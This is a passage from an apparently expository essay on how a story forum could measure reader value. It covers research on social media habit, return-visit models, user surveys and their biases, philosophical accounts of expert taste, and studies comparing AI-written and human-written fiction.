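Allcott and colleagues tested self-control separately by giving some participants, again at random, a tool for setting daily time limits on their own phones. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained them, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People probably wouldn't give up money to restrict their use of an app if they regarded each use as a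 good decision.

The researchers estimate from both tests that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of the time people spent on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the directly observed effect of the limits because it includes a modelled long-run effect of habit. It also depends on assumptions, such as how habits fade. The participants had answered online adverts early in the pandemic, and the surveys walked them through setting limits that matched their own ideal. Without that help, the limits would probably have reduced use by less. However, the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population.

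Allcott and colleagues measured minutes of use, which people can cut by ending visits sooner as well as by visiting less often. They have less evidence about the decision to open an app. Over 70 per cent of participants said they often or always checked their phone as soon as they woke up, and presumably few were weighing the alternatives when they did.

The time people spend on these apps can still be worth something to them. The 2026 brief estimates the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, and cites estimates that single platforms give their American users between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in value. Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. For most of these people, coming back was probably a fair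 sign that they got something out of the apps, but how much they used them was a poor guide to how much they got.

### Staying because others stay

Someone can return to a service deliberately, not out of habit or weakness of will, and still wish it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with real money in which college students put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram. The prices students set for leaving alone implied that the platforms were worth having. When the researchers accounted for the disadvantage of being left out, the average value was negative for both platforms.

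Suppose a reader would score her life at 0 if the forum had never existed. Now that her whole book club is on it, she would score her life at −1 if she joins them, because the forum takes up her evenings, and at −3 if she is the only one who stays away. She comes back every day, and she's right to, since −1 is better than −3. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the forum looks good by comparison because it has lowered W, the value of her alternative.

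Waiting longer won't correct this, since she will still be there in two years. The objection is serious for a network that holds everybody's friends, and weaker for a library of short stories or a chatbot that people use alone.

### Can timing separate impulse from value?

A team mostly at Meta has tried to rescue return visits from the problem of impulse. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, agree that time within a session mixes impulse with value, so they look at when people come back. They assume that a gripping session brings people back soon or not at all, while the pull of a worthwhile one lasts longer. They also find the all-or-nothing choice in Kleinberg and colleagues' model unsatisfactory. In theirs, the rate of a user's visits rises and falls with experience:

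visit rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is a base rate, the sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. Each session directly triggers α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through value. The two βs set how fast each effect fades, and β₁ is larger.

Suppose two stories each lead to 0.3 extra visits. Readers return to the first on impulse, an effect with a half-life of one day, and to the second because they valued it, an effect with a half-life of 14 days. Within a day, the first story has produced half of its extra visits and the second about 5 per cent. After a week, the first has less than 1 per cent of its extra visits still to come and the second has 71 per cent. A company that counts only next-day returns would therefore rate the first story about ten times as highly as the second, although both eventually produce the same number of extra visits.

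Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the model is right and some mild conditions hold, a record of sessions is enough to separate the two effects. In their simulations, users got far more value from recommendations chosen this way than from those chosen for engagement. But simulated users behave as researchers program them to, so this only shows that the method works where its assumptions hold.

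Return visits may fail to show value when habit drives them. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the gap that remained after the payments shrank by only about a third from one three-week period to the next. Agarwal and colleagues' method would count such slow fading as value. They acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, where someone may keep coming back whatever the visits are like. A worthwhile session and one that fed a habit can both bring a reader back a month later, in which case timing can't distinguish them. Timing can still identify content whose pull fades within days, which includes a good deal of clickbait.

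Some evidence from a live service suggests that return rates capture things that viewing measures miss. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people carry on with a video or product page after realising that they don't want it. They call this tolerance, and a simple click count records it as interest. When they tried recommenders that treated tolerance differently from interest on a video platform with millions of users, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67 per cent. So at least some of the viewing that engagement measures had counted as success was putting people off. Zou and colleagues also caution that people may come back from habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

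### "Likely to return" and "worth your time"

Meta has data that bear directly on whether people return after videos they thought worthwhile. For *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries right after a recommended video. One question was whether the video had been worth their time. Another, shown separately, was how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". A third was how well the video matched their interests.

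The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. Their starting model already used many inputs, including each user's activity over the past 28 days and earlier the same day. They added the answers to one question at a time and checked whether the predictions improved.

They measured this with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen user who came back than to a randomly chosen user who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

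| What the model used | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Plus "likely to return" | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Plus "worth your time" | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Plus "matches my interests" | 0.838 | 0.635 |

The model ranked 86 of every 100 pairs correctly with the "likely to return" answers, up from 83 without them. The "worth your time" answers made no detectable difference.

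The first question's success is less impressive than it looks, because it measures nearly the same thing the model predicts. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" after a video she disliked. The gain was largest among users with little history, as one would expect if the answers partly reflect how often a person uses the app, since the model already had that information for regular users.

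The failure of the second question has two possible explanations. One is that "worth your time" is a poor question. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe called it a low bar, and said that in practice it hardly separates videos that were somewhat worth people's time from those that were very much worth it. If nearly everyone gives a similar answer, the answers can't predict much, and retention might still closely track how worthwhile people found the videos.

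The other reading is that the question works, but people come back to the app the next day at much the same rate whether or not the last video was worth watching.

Users' average answers to the two questions, within a type of content, had a correlation of 0.63 (95 per cent interval 0.61 to 0.65), which counts against the idea that the answers are pure noise. (The preprint by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave the interval as 0.71 to 0.75, which can't be right because it leaves out 0.63. The published version corrects it.) So "worth your time" shares something with the question that did predict returns, but apparently not the part that predicts them. The shared part could be a liking for certain kinds of video, or just some people's tendency to give generous answers to any survey.

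One video is also a tiny part of a day's viewing, and one day is a short time to wait for an effect. If worth acts as slowly as clickbait filters did at Facebook, it could have a large effect after a year but no detectable effect the next day. Bakhshi and colleagues concede that their results don't establish any longer-run value to users, although they still promise to capture it in the paper's subtitle. Following up with the same people after six or twelve months would help to separate the two readings. Collecting several answers from each person would also help, by showing whether "likely to return" varies with the video or mostly with the viewer.

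Meta has already used the first question to rank videos. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the answers, used its predictions to adjust the ranking, and ran a 14-day experiment. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large (0.026). Reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36 per cent and "not interested" clicks by 2.6 per cent. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since complaints are much rarer than visits. But users had noticeably less to complain about, and a team that tracked only return visits would barely have seen a difference.

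## Can people simply be asked what they like?

Only some users in Meta's experiment took the trouble to complain. A survey can reach the rest. The forum can pick 1,000 readers at random, including those who have never voted, and ask them about a story. It can also write to people who have left and ask them why, whereas its logs show only the date of their last visit.

Surveys can also measure what people value rather than what holds their attention. Suppose a reader spends ten minutes on an angry quarrel under a story. The log records ten minutes whether she enjoyed them or wished she had closed the page. In a survey, she can tell the forum that she doesn't want to see more quarrels like it.

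### What Twitter users said about their timelines

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would retweet them, reply to them, linger on them and so on. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (*PNAS Nexus*, March 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues used data they collected that February to check whether users wanted the tweets that this ranking picked.

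The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them and covered the page so they couldn't read ahead. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all these tweets in random order. They reported what the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also said whether it was hostile to a political side and how it changed their opinion of each side.

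People choose whom to follow, so the chronological list already reflects any taste for angry authors. The comparison shows what the ranking added:

| What participants judged | Ranked minus chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
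| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The standard deviation here measures how much judgements of the chronological tweets varied. If those judgements followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the ranked timeline angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones.

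Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so their answers mostly agreed with the engagement ranking. The two differed on political tweets, where the ranking favoured angry ones and participants wanted its choices less than the chronological ones. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

But those experiments involved other users, and the audit did not record what its participants clicked. It compared their answers with a ranking based on predicted engagement, so some of the gap could come from poor predictions rather than from a difference between what these people click and what they want.

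Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on the survey. For each participant, they took about twenty tweets, scored each one 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. A company that ranked by such answers might show people more of what they already agree with.

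That danger may depend on how the tweets are chosen. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. With a larger pool, readers might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents.

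A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), also found that X's ranking conflicts with the values users say they hold. It collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. Users' stated values correlated on average at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats. In a repeat of the study, the correlation with the promoted values was slightly positive for Republicans and still negative for Democrats.

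### Answers that make people look good

Perhaps Twitter's users enjoyed the angry political tweets and didn't want to admit it. This would be social-desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a systematic gap between a person's true attitude and the answer they give when they expect someone to judge it against a social norm.

A man might enjoy a tweet that mocks the other party. When a survey asks whether he wants to see more like it, he believes that people like him think one should say no. He would find it unpleasant either to break this norm by saying yes or to misreport what he likes by saying no, so he says no if breaking the norm bothers him more. Many other respondents believe the same norm exists, so the errors don't average out.

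Bursztyn and colleagues give three reasons why people care about the norm. People may fear a material penalty, such as a fine, they may fear the opinion of others, or they may want to think well of themselves. An anonymous survey can reduce both fears if respondents believe it is anonymous. It does little about the wish to think well of themselves, because respondents still know what they answered.

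Researchers can measure the bias when they have records to check the answers against. In a study of Ugandan businesses that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, about 85 per cent of the firms that had evaded tax denied it. In Norwegian election surveys, by contrast, 96 per cent of answers about voting matched the official register. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined thirty years of experiments on sensitive questions and found that the bias was often below ten percentage points and sometimes negligible. The bias on the forum is probably near the low end, because there is no legal penalty for enjoying vampire romances.

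A simple test for the bias is to compare what people tell an interviewer with what they enter on a form. In a Norwegian experiment after the 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web form. By phone, 4.2 per cent falsely claimed to have voted, against 2.8 per cent on the web. Only 0.3 per cent in either group denied a vote they had cast, and random mistakes would not favour the respectable answer so heavily.

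Researchers can also ask people about their peers. *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) surveyed 338 university students this way. According to The Hechinger Report, 60 per cent said they used AI and 90 per cent said the average student did. Some students were probably hiding their own use, though others may have misjudged their classmates. Norms about AI use can also change with the setting. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that employees whose bosses want them to use AI might exaggerate their use, and Imas agreed that context matters.

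### Why people over-report watching the news

The best-documented error in surveys of media use is that people overstate how much news they watch. Social-desirability bias probably isn't the cause, though the error looks like it. *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (Prior, 2009) compared a large American telephone survey from 2000 with Nielsen's figures, which come from meters attached to television sets. Nielsen put the audience for the evening network news at 30 to 35 million people on an average weekday, while the survey answers implied 85 to 110 million for most of the year.

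The exaggeration also varied by age. Survey estimates were about twice Nielsen's for people aged 55 and over, and more than eight times Nielsen's for those aged 18 to 34. Prior calculates that an older person who reported three days of viewing in the past week had probably watched more than a young person who reported five. The survey was better at showing change. Both sources recorded a rise of almost a quarter between late summer and the November election. A company could have used this survey to track an audience over a few months, but it would have badly misjudged the difference between young and old viewers.

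An obvious explanation is that people claim to watch the news because good citizens are supposed to. Prior tested this with a list experiment in another paper from the same year, *Improving Media Effects Research through Better Measurement of News Exposure*. In a list experiment, respondents hear a list of activities and report only how many they did, so they can admit to one without revealing it to the interviewer.

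One random group heard four items: having a cup of coffee, making a phone call, going to the movies and taking a shower. They had done 2.55 of these on average the day before. Another group heard the same four items plus watching a news programme on television, and their average was 3.26. Since chance alone decided who heard which list, the extra item should account for the difference:

3.26 − 2.55 = 0.71

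So about 71 per cent had watched the news, although no individual had said that they watched it. When the interviewer asked a third group directly, 66 per cent said they had watched. If people exaggerated to impress the interviewer, the direct figure should have been higher.

Estimates from list experiments are imprecise. If the answers in both groups had a standard deviation of about 0.8, the margin of error on the 71 per cent would be roughly 13 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest bias. But a modest bias would not explain a survey audience three times the size of Nielsen's. The list format also can't stop people from wanting to look good to themselves.

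List experiments can also mislead. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked the method against records for individual people, and in both it was less accurate than a direct question. Among the Ugandan firms, list experiments had a false positive rate of about 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for direct questions. The researchers blamed the complexity of the task. If a list experiment gives a higher figure than a direct question, people may therefore be answering more honestly, or the task may be confusing them.

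Prior next tested whether respondents were answering carelessly. Those asked to think for at least 15 seconds reported 4.9 days of news in a typical week, not significantly different from the 4.7 reported without the instruction. When the interviewer invited people to reconsider, only 13 per cent changed their answer, and almost half of those who did gave a higher figure.

A single sentence before the question had more effect. In the telephone survey, people reported watching network news on 2.6 days in the past week. Those who first heard that few Americans watch it on a typical evening reported about half a day less. This fits both explanations, because the sentence makes a low answer more respectable and gives people a better idea of what is normal.

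So Prior told another group that *many* Americans watch the news. People who wanted to look good should then have claimed more viewing, but this group reported 0.4 days less than people who weren't told this. Prior concludes that people can't recall each evening's viewing and have to estimate it, often from how interested in politics they feel, and that a comparison with others helps them estimate better. In an online repeat, telling people that many Americans watch had no clear effect overall, and the evidence of an effect was weak even among people who took longer to answer.

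The forum can avoid most of this by not asking readers how often they did something when its logs already show the answer. It can also ask about a story as soon as someone finishes it. But finding out whether a year of reading was worth it still requires questions that depend on memory.

### People who don't answer

The telephone survey in Prior's comparison with Nielsen had a response rate of 31 per cent. As with votes, the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and then

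error in the average = (1 − r) × (A − S)

where r is the share of people who answer, A is the average among them and S is the average among those who stay silent. Suppose the forum also gets answers from 31 per cent of the readers it asks. If 70 per cent of them like the new stories, but only 50 per cent of the silent ones do, the survey overstates approval by 0.69 × 20, or about 14 points.

Researchers often correct for uneven response rates by giving more weight to groups that answered too rarely. But if bored readers of every age ignore the survey, adjusting for age won't recover their opinions. The Twitter audit had a related problem because it included only people willing to install an extension that read their timelines. Of its participants, 53 per cent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 per cent of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and Democrats were also over-represented.

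A steady bias like this matters less when the forum compares two versions of its model, unless the new version drives bored readers away before the survey appears.

### Questions that are hard to answer

Many surveys ask what people would do. A reader can sincerely say that she would read a monthly essay on the craft of fiction and then never open one, because saying yes takes far less effort than half an hour of reading. Economists call this error hypothetical bias, and they often deal with it by giving the answer real consequences. The study of what students would accept to give up TikTok or Instagram used real money for this reason. The forum could ask readers which of two stories they want to receive that evening, and then send them the one they choose.

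The wording of a question also affects the answers. In a 1989 test that Prior describes, people reported more news viewing when asked about "a typical week" than about "the past week". They also reported more evening entertainment, so they were probably not just trying to seem well informed. Meta also got different results when it asked users whether a video was worth their time than when it asked whether they were likely to return.

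A harder problem is that people may have no preference until someone asks. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments in which people contradicted themselves about pairs of bets. One bet might give a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 and the other a 10 per cent chance of winning $90, so that both are worth $9 on average. With pairs like this, many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth.

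A common explanation is that people give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose, and to the size of the prize when they name a price in dollars. Both answers may be honest and careful, and people have no settled ranking that would show which one is mistaken.

Something similar could happen with stories. A reader asked to choose may pick a neat thriller over an ambitious chapter that doesn't quite work, yet give the chapter more stars. The formula in the first section depends on a true liking, C, that exists before anyone measures it. For this reader, C may depend on whether the forum uses choices or ratings. Votes have the same problem because they also come in both forms.

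Some preferences are more stable. Someone who can't stand horror will say so however the question is worded. People are more likely to make up a preference on the spot when the item is unfamiliar or when they have to trade one quality against another. Surveys of considered preferences are meant to give people time and information first, but their questions still have to be worded in some way.

### When does a gap count as bias?

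Prior could treat the survey answers as errors because people either watched the news or they didn't. Nielsen's meters also make mistakes, but they measure the same fact. No meter records whether someone liked a story. The forum's reader says she wants fewer cliffhangers and then reads six instalments in a row. To conclude from her reading that the survey is biased, we have to assume that reading reveals what she really wants.

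Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, partly because people lose little by misstating their preferences. On that view, a reader who says she dislikes cliffhangers but keeps reading actually likes them and is flattering herself. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, she may have meant what she said and read on from impulse, which would produce the same survey answer and reading log.

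What people do isn't consistent either. Epstein and colleagues recorded some of their participants' own activity on X for a day. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their stated values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the average correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply to argue, yet X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The correlations are based on fewer than 1,000 actions by 149 people, but they suggest that part of the gap between what X's users say and what they do comes from which actions the company counts.

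Social-desirability bias could also explain why the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues differs from a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues. On Facebook, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preferences did. On Twitter, stated preferences favoured the user's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party deliberately, whereas other group loyalties work more by impulse. But people may also find it easier to admit preferring their own party than their own race. If so, clicks on Facebook were closer to what people wanted than their survey answers, which were closer to what they thought they ought to want.

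## When experts and the audience disagree, is the audience wrong?

Readers on the forum rated the new stories higher, but the panel of editors preferred the old ones. Even if everyone answered honestly, the company has to decide whose answer counts. One view is that the editors know more about fiction, so the readers are mistaken. Two famous arguments support this view, one based on what experts can perceive and the other on what they have experienced.

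### Hume's wine tasters

It is hard to see how a reader could be wrong about what she likes. The Scottish philosopher David Hume states this doubt in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) before trying to answer it. On this view, a belief can be false because it describes something outside the believer, but a feeling describes no such thing, so a thousand people can respond to one poem in a thousand different ways without anyone being mistaken. Yet Hume adds that nobody really treats all tastes as equal, since we ignore anyone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton.

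Hume's solution is that certain qualities in a work tend to please people, and some people detect them better than others. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask and both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

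The two tasters seemed to contradict each other, but both were right, so editors who complain about different faults in a story aren't necessarily guessing.

Hume says a good judge has good sense, a fine perception of detail, practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice, and that the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. He avoids circularity because he doesn't identify good judges only by their liking for good books. Whether someone has these qualities is, he says, a question of fact that people can argue about with evidence. The forum could test editors' perception of detail by changing the colour of a character's eyes halfway through a story and checking which editors notice.

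Hume also gives a reason to distrust quick votes. Some showy writing pleases at first but soon grows tiresome, so he wants a judge to read a work more than once, which few people who upvote a story will have done.

But the key in the cask doesn't prove as much as Hume needs. It shows that the wine had touched iron and leather, not that the drinkers who tasted neither enjoyed it any less. Similarly, a contradiction between two chapters doesn't spoil a story for readers who never notice it. A lead key, though, could harm drinkers who couldn't taste it, just as a false statement in a chatbot's medical advice could harm users who don't notice the error.

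Hume accepts that experts have no authority over some differences in taste. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and nothing can show that one of these preferences is correct. The same is true of a preference for plain or ornate prose. So even on Hume's account, an editor who marks a story down for being too ornate may only be reporting her own temperament.

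### Mill's judges who know both pleasures

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), gives authority to people with wider experience. He argues that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these people disagree, the majority decides. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, notes that Mill relies on the same judges to measure both the quantity and the quality of a pleasure.

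Mill in effect proposes a vote open only to qualified people. Someone who has read plenty of both vampire romances and experimental fiction can say which she prefers, but someone who has read only vampire romances can't.

One objection to Mill is that people who know both pleasures often choose the one he calls lower. Mill replies that some choose it out of weakness, as people damage their health while knowing that health is worth more. Others, he says, can no longer enjoy the higher pleasure, because that ability is easily lost without use.

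The second reply makes the test hard to fail. If someone who knows both pleasures calmly prefers the lower, Mill can always say that she has lost the ability to enjoy the higher. But experts can also lose the ability to enjoy the lower. An editor who has read four thousand submissions may no longer be able to enjoy a romance with a predictable ending, and then she doesn't know both pleasures either.

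Mill's judges must still be able to enjoy both kinds of story, and the forum would probably find more such people among its keenest members than on its panel of editors. It could give several hundred members ten stories from each version of the model and ask which version they preferred only after they had read them all. This would apply Mill's argument better than deferring to the editors would, but it still wouldn't show what a newcomer would enjoy now.

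### Why should a reader care what experts enjoy?

Suppose Hume's ideal judges exist and all prefer the old stories. In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why an ordinary person should care what they prefer, since she isn't an ideal critic and already enjoys what she reads.

Levinson's answer starts from masterpieces, works that people have gone on admiring across generations and cultures. Critics who can fully appreciate these works have shown that they can recognise what gives people unusually rewarding experiences. Their approval of another work is therefore evidence that she could get more from it than from what she reads now, if she learned to appreciate it. (Philosophers have made a similar move about a person's own good, by asking what she would advise herself to want if she were fully informed.)

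This is a good answer for someone choosing what to read over the next ten years, but a weaker one for the forum. Critics who have proved their judgment on Homer may be no better than anyone else at judging a new vampire serial. Readers may also need years of practice before they get the reward, while someone reading a forum story on her phone has about twenty minutes to enjoy it.

Levinson later worried, in *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste* (2010), that if everyone tried to become an ideal critic, people would lose the differences in taste that make them individuals. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* rejects his solutions and suggests that the problem may not be real. A company faces a more practical version of the problem, because its members will still want different things whatever ideal critics agree on.

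In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used surveys from the 1960s to show that French people's preferences in music, art and food varied with their education and social origins. He argued that people learn refined taste at home and at school, and that it works as cultural capital, an asset that brings social standing and that parents can pass on to their children. On this account, an editor who calls a story vulgar is also setting herself apart from the people who like it.

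Where a judgement comes from doesn't settle whether it is correct. In Hume's story, Sancho Panza boasts that a palate for wine runs in his family, and the key found in the cask showed that his kinsmen had judged the wine correctly. But Bourdieu's account does make agreement among experts a weaker reason to trust them, since they may agree only because they had the same teachers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites the critic Mark McGurl on how the slogan of American writing programmes changed from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the following decades. A panel of editors from either period could have unanimously rejected stories that a panel from the other period loved.

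Hiding the author's name and reputation from the editors would remove one kind of snobbery, but not a trained dislike of a certain sort of sentence.

### Four reasons for disagreement

Editors and readers may disagree for several reasons, each with different consequences for a company that wants to use expert ratings as its standard.

| Why experts and the audience differ | What follows for expert ratings |
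|---|---|
| Experts notice faults the audience can't see | They can show that a fault exists, but not that the audience enjoys the work less because of it |
| Experts apply a different criterion | They measure something else, and neither side need be wrong |
| Experts have seen more and value novelty | They may predict what the audience will think after more exposure, but not what it thinks now |
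| Experts are unreliable | A few ratings show little, and the company needs more experts or better questions |

In the formula from the first section, experts who use a different criterion are measuring a different C, while unreliable experts have a large random error e. The explanations can apply at the same time, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

### Readers, writers and clichés

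*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes an experiment that resembles the forum's problem. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all graduates or students of master's programmes in creative writing. They and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. These readers were the 28 experts, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

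In one condition, the AI models received the same instructions as the human writers. In the other, the researchers first trained ChatGPT on the author's complete works. The table shows the odds that readers chose the AI passage, divided by the odds that they chose the human one. A value above 1 means they preferred the AI passage.

| Readers | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
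|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | 1.82 | 5.42 |

The writers and the general readers disagreed about the AI that had only instructions. After the training, both groups preferred the AI, which won about 58 per cent of comparisons among the writers and 70 per cent among the general readers.

Clichés account for some of this change. Before the training, the more confidently a detection program identified a passage as AI text, the less the writers liked it. General readers showed no such dislike. The researchers estimate that stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, explained about 16 per cent of the effect among the writers. After the training, that share was too small to distinguish from zero.

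A cliché bothers only people who have met the phrase many times before. The writers may have disliked the AI's clichés because they had read more. If so, their ratings could predict how forum members will come to feel, since a member who reads three AI stories a night will soon know the phrases the model overuses as well as any editor does. The company could check whether members who have read hundreds of these stories agree with the editors more than new members do. The check would have to include members who have left.

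The two groups also seem to have been looking for different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the reasons that the writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the inner lives of characters. A reader who wants an easy read isn't wrong to choose one. But stated reasons are an imperfect guide, because a general reader may respond to narrative voice as a trained writer does, lack the term for it, and just write that the passage flows.

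The researchers later told 21 of the writers that they had sometimes preferred the AI's text. Some then questioned their own criteria, and some decided that the point of writing lay in the author's intentions and process rather than in the quality of the text. Bourdieu might have expected this, because training the AI and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, and a style that anybody can buy so cheaply no longer sets anyone apart. A kinder explanation is that the writers had always cared who was speaking to them, which the blind test concealed.

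Newer models have replaced the ones in this experiment, and a 450-word passage is too short to reveal an incoherent plot. The writers might have found more to object to in a whole novel.

### A rule that listeners rejected

Blind students who watch a recorded lecture need a spoken description of the slides that fits into the lecturer's pauses. In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) compiled 45 rules for these descriptions, 24 from professional guidelines and 21 of their own. They made pairs of descriptions that differed on one point, such as length, and asked four blind or low-vision people which they preferred. A language model judged the same pairs by the rules.

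One rule says that when a lecturer points at the screen and talks about "this term", the description should name the thing she is pointing at. On this rule, the listeners' choices matched the language model's in 115 of 129 cases (89.1 per cent). The researchers had added the rule themselves, so the result is better evidence for their judgement than for the older professional guidelines.

On length, the listeners' choices matched the professional standard in 16 of 97 cases (16.5 per cent). Careless answers would have matched about half the time, so the low figure suggests that the listeners really did prefer longer descriptions than the standard allows. Someone who rated descriptions by that standard would have predicted these listeners' choices less accurately than a coin toss.

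This result is weaker evidence against the professionals than it seems. Their rule exists to stop a describer from talking over the lecturer, and the experiment removed that problem. Listeners heard each description on its own, outside the lecture, so a long one never made them miss anything the lecturer said. In the actual recordings, half of the available pauses lasted no more than half a second.

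So the listeners were probably right about which description they preferred to hear, but the professionals may still be right about which one works in a lecture. Playing both versions within the recording would help settle that question. Four listeners are also too few to represent blind students in general, and these four often disagreed with each other.

### Committees and crowds

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of judgement on a much larger scale in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in fields from mathematics to jokes. In their scheme, gatekeepers accept or reject each submission, curators pick a few winners, and community members vote. For academic papers, they count conference acceptance as gatekeeping, a prize as curation and citations as votes.

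The features of a paper that predict citations are only partly the same as those that predict prizes. Ranking the features by importance for each outcome gives two lists with a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

Random error makes such figures smaller than they should be:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If both were 0.7, which is only a guess, the true correlation would be about 0.67. Prizes and citations would then be more closely correlated than the raw figure suggests, but they would still reward different things.

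This difference is more likely to come from different criteria than from ignorance, because the people who cite papers are researchers too. A researcher may cite a dull paper because it contains a dataset she needs, while a prize committee looks for outstanding work. If experts disagree this much when their tasks differ, a disagreement between editors and readers is weak evidence that the readers have missed something.

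Spangher and colleagues also studied a Reddit community for short stories. They trained one model on the full text and another on scores for criteria that people can put into words, such as whether the prose reads smoothly aloud. The AUC for predicting which stories got more upvotes was 0.792 with the text and 0.665 with the criteria. Since 0.5 is chance, the criteria captured

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57 per cent

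of what the text could predict. For lists of the best stories, which curators had chosen, the criteria captured all of it.

In these stories, expert taste was easier to describe than popular taste, though one might have expected the reverse. The forum's editors could probably write down much of what they look for, which would let others check and dispute it. But an editor with a checklist would miss a good part of what readers vote for, even if she tried to judge on their behalf. Some of what she would miss may reflect something other than liking, although the researchers tried to remove influences such as the time of posting.

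### How much do experts agree?

If the editors' preferences are mostly random, the company doesn't need to explain why they differ from the readers'. A common check is whether experts agree with one another. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, asked 20 professional designers to choose between two versions of a mobile app screen in each of 600 pairs. On average, two designers made the same choice 62.4 per cent of the time.

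That sounds reasonable until one remembers that two people who toss coins agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

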